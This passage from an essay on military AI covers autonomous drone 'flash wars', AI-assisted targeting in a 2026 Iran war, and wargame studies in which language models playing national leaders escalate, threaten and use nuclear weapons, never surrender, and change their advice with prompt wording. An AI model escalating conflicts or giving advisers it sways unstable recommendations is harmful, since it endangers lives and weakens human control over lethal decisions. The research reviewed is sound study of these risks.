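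| 3 seconds | Norvian drones begin to fall, and the rest fire at the trucks that launched the Sudrian swarm |
| 10 seconds | The first truck burns, with four soldiers inside |
| 30 seconds | Officers on both sides see an alarm on their screens |
| 5 minutes | The shooting has stopped, and each army has recordings of the other one attacking |

Both programs worked as their designers intended. Norvia's drones scattered because a scattered swarm is harder to hit, and Sudria's fired because real attackers often scatter before they strike. The trouble came from how the two programs interacted, which, as Altmann and Sauer point out, armies can't test in advance.

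One example of programs driving each other to extremes comes from commerce. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen found that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the other charged about 1.27 times its rival's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. A person would have about seven weeks to notice if the programs updated once a day, but less than a minute if they updated once a second.

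Retaliation can grow in the same way. If each side answers an attack with 1.2 times the force of that attack, the twentieth reply is 38 times as strong as the first attack. At 0.8 times, the twentieth reply is only about 1% as strong, and the exchange dies out. So a flash war needs both fast machines and a rule that answers each attack with greater force. Unlike a run of price changes, it must also stop when the swarms run out of drones. The fighting at the river would probably end by itself, but four soldiers would be dead and each government would believe the other had started it.

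### Why a stock exchange can call a halt

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. High-speed trading programs played a large part in this "flash crash". An automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

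Because every trade passes through an exchange, it can stop all traders at the same moment, and no trader loses by pausing first. Nobody has that power over two armies. If Norvia's commander grounds his drones while Sudria's are still firing, he may lose them all. And no one can undo the deaths of the soldiers in the truck.

During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, some caused by sunlight on clouds and by training tapes loaded by mistake. People kept these warnings from leading to war. Altmann and Sauer note that officers had time to check them because missiles took 10–30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. They fear that armies will give up this safeguard to gain a few seconds in battle.

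Armies also have an interest in keeping human control over when weapons fire, because software that fires too readily at the enemy may also fire at their own forces. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified them. A flash war also requires autonomous weapons on both sides. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones against each other without starting a flash war, but people steered most of those drones or fixed their targets beforehand.

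*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which players commanded automated forces. The players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation.

Using autonomy as a signal is risky. A government that hands control to its machines is threatening to let events escalate beyond its control, but its opponent can't easily see which setting a drone is on, so the threat may go unnoticed even though the danger is real. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If Sudria pulled back half its drones to ease tensions, Norvian software might classify the move as preparation for another attack. This evidence comes from one exploratory game about machines that mostly didn't exist yet, so it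 can't show how often such escalation would happen.

### Three clocks

Wars run on several clocks at once, and AI does not speed them all up equally.

| Clock | Typical length | Who decides | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Seconds to minutes | Weapons and their crews | Detecting, aiming and firing |
| Campaign | Hours to days | Commanders and their staffs | Finding targets and planning strikes |
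| Political decision to join | Days to weeks | Heads of government, cabinets and parliaments | Gathering information and drafting options |

A flash war escalates as fast as the weapons engage each other, but whether a local war spreads usually depends on slower political decisions. China took 116 days to enter the Korean War, and the Gulf states took weeks to join the fight against Iran. The mobilisation timetables of 1914 are the best precedent for military machinery that outpaces diplomacy, and even they ran over days.

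The speed of fighting matters most where the forces of two great powers already face each other. If American and Chinese drones fought near Taiwan, neither government would need to decide to join, because their forces would already be fighting. Their leaders would still have to decide whether to continue after the first few minutes, but by then people would be dead and ships might be on fire.

A faster military campaign can also leave political leaders less time to decide. Suppose a great power's partner can hold out for 20 days and help takes 12 days to arrive. The great power has eight days to decide whether to send it. If faster targeting lets the attacker win in 14 days, the great power has only two, so a 30% shorter campaign cuts the time to decide by 75%.

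### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 Iran war is the best evidence so far about the pace of a military campaign fought with AI. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, *The Washington Post* reported that Maven, a targeting system Palantir supplies to the American military, had proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, partly by using Anthropic's Claude model. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that people always made the final decision on what to shoot.

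How much that decision means depends on how long officers spend on it. Twenty officers can review 1,000 targets in a little over four hours if they spend five minutes on each. At 30 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in a single shift. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data. Those early reports didn't establish whether AI helped choose the school, but a hurried reviewer is unlikely to notice that target data is out of date.

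Faster targeting did not bring a quick victory, and it does not seem to have determined how quickly other countries joined. American planners had weeks before the attack to choose targets, and Iran's first attacks on its neighbours mostly used weapons that do not need AI.

But fast targeting may have made the war harder to stop. After the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, the country's president could not call off its attacks on the Gulf. An attacker that can destroy much of its enemy's command in a day may also kill the people who could have agreed to a ceasefire.

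### Language models as national leaders

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars alongside a slower danger, in which defence planners rely on software that fails in unfamiliar conditions and can't explain its recommendations. That could directly affect the pace of political decisions. To find out what such software might recommend, researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of simulated countries.

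*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in a simulation of eight invented nations. In each run, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Most actions were peaceful, but the nations built up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not received the usual training to follow human preferences, escalated the most.

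That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compares 107 national security experts, divided into 21 teams, with whole teams simulated by GPT-3.5 and by GPT-4. All the teams face the same crisis. An American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan meets a crowd of small Chinese militia boats, and the players first decide when the group may fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The president then sets the weapon to automatic regardless of their advice, and it misfires, killing Chinese crew members. The players then plan what to do next.

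GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. Some of the differences were dangerous. GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often when the instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. The players' supposed backgrounds also had little effect on the models' choices. Teams of "strict pacifists" chose much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths".

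The human experts were often aggressive too. After the misfire, about 90% of the teams that had made an aggressive first move made another, and about two thirds of the teams that had started more cautiously made an aggressive move. But Lamparth and colleagues counted gathering foreign intelligence and increasing arms production as aggressive, so we can't conclude from these figures that most teams wanted a war.

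Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, which companies have since replaced several times, so the results are better evidence about how to run such tests than about what a current model would do.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options based on Kahn's escalation ladder. Sometimes the game replaced a side's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

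At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a lesser attack to the maximum.

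The result that bears most closely on time is what happened to GPT-5.2 when the game had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest level of escalation | 175 | 900 |

Level 175 is nuclear posturing, and an explicit threat of all-out nuclear attack comes at 850. A model that seemed almost too restrained in one kind of crisis was ready to use nuclear weapons in another. But the deadline games also had different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time and story. A game deadline also differs from having little time to think. GPT-5.2 had as much time for each move as before, but it could factor in that being behind on the last turn meant losing for good.

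A larger test had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 multiple-choice scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, at 8–22% depending on the model.

The gap between Jensen and colleagues' 2% and Payne's 20 games out of 21 is smaller than it looks, because the 2% is a share of single answers, not of whole games. An average game had about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because two models kept provoking each other in games that one of them had to win.

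The benchmark's most worrying result is that models often changed their answers to the same question. The models answered every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical situations, models also chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

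### How much simulated play can prove

Small changes in instructions can greatly change the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which a nuclear launch was certain to win and the opponent could not retaliate. In the version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time. It launched 93% of the time when told to write out all its reasoning in English, and 37% when told to write it in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

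The prompt described leaders who expected to win and left out civilians. Many human players would also launch in a board game with that setup. Touchent's experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model would recommend a real nuclear strike, but good evidence that a model's advice can depend on wording no general would think important.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. They reran a version of the eight-nation game with a small model that had little safety training. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

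The method takes little effort and is worth using. But if 50 words in a prompt can halve the escalation, different wording could presumably increase it, and a staff officer in a crisis is more likely to ask how to win than how to calm things down. Even with the new prompt, the nations were more hostile at the end of the 14 days than at the start.

Like human players in a wargame, the models had nothing to lose, but people know what a war would do to them and their families. A model's lack of fear could make it reckless, or it could mean that the model responds to the exercise as a game. Researchers can't tell which from the moves alone.

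In Payne's games, the models' decisions took effect at once. A real president advised by a model could reject its recommendation, ask for another or wait. The simulations are therefore better evidence about the quality of the models' advice than about the chance of war.

### Who would decide on nuclear weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz doubts that leaders will hand decisions on nuclear use to machines, because they want to control how far a conflict escalates and their armed forces want weapons that work. He expects the temptation to automate to depend on how sure a country is that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States can keep people in charge, but a government that fears losing its whole arsenal in one strike, such as North Korea's or perhaps Pakistan's, has more reason to automate.

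This argument is persuasive about the launch order itself, but leaders also depend on what their warning systems show them. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was a malfunction and told his superiors. An officer with a more impressive machine might have believed the warning. Horowitz calls the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement automation bias. He cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their other instruments correctly showed otherwise.

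AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten to confirm the launch, the president has 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirms the launch in two minutes would give the president 28. (The two confirmation times are invented.) But the extra time is useful only if officers trust the software about as much as it deserves. Horowitz expects them to trust it too much at first and too little after it has made some mistakes, and he worries more about the early period.

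Checking the software beforehand would help, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a way to verify that an advanced model won't make a decision that leads to catastrophe.

### Measures that buy time

Hotlines are too slow to stop a fight at machine speed. In the fight at the river, nobody would have picked up the telephone within the first thirty seconds. But hotlines can still help to prevent the next round. According to India, Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3.35 p.m. on 10 May 2025, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. The call did not end the fighting by itself, since the United States was also pressing both governments, but the two armies had a working line they could use as soon as their leaders wanted to stop.

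Agreements on incidents apply earlier, before anyone has fired. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks, and their navies held regular talks about incidents. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, in which governments would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. It was still a proposal in 2026. If Norvian officers had told Sudria that their drones scatter when they detect a missile threat, Sudria could have programmed its own drones not to fire in response. Governments will be reluctant to reveal such details because an enemy could use them to win.

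Keeping swarms far apart would give away fewer secrets. A swarm flying at 200 kilometres an hour can reach a stationary one two kilometres away in 36 seconds. At 50 kilometres, it takes 15 minutes, and radar operators on both sides can check that the gap is still there. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement to keep autonomous swarms from meeting at all, or to put nuclear forces off limits to them, but thought states would refuse because they would have to give up too much military power.

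A government can, on its own, programme its drones to evade before they fire, or to reply with less force than was used against them, and accept that it will sometimes lose a few. Such losses are much easier to accept for cheap drones than for crewed aircraft. They are harder to accept when the drones protect a warship or a radar that the government can't do without.

The most widespread measure is a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made one in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have also endorsed a broader, legally non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

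These promises are easy to make because most leaders already want to keep that control, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do. The promises also mostly concern the final decision, so a government could keep its word while software selected which warnings its president saw. A promise to keep people in early-warning centres would cover more of the danger. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China might both accept such an agreement, since neither wants to start a war by mistake.
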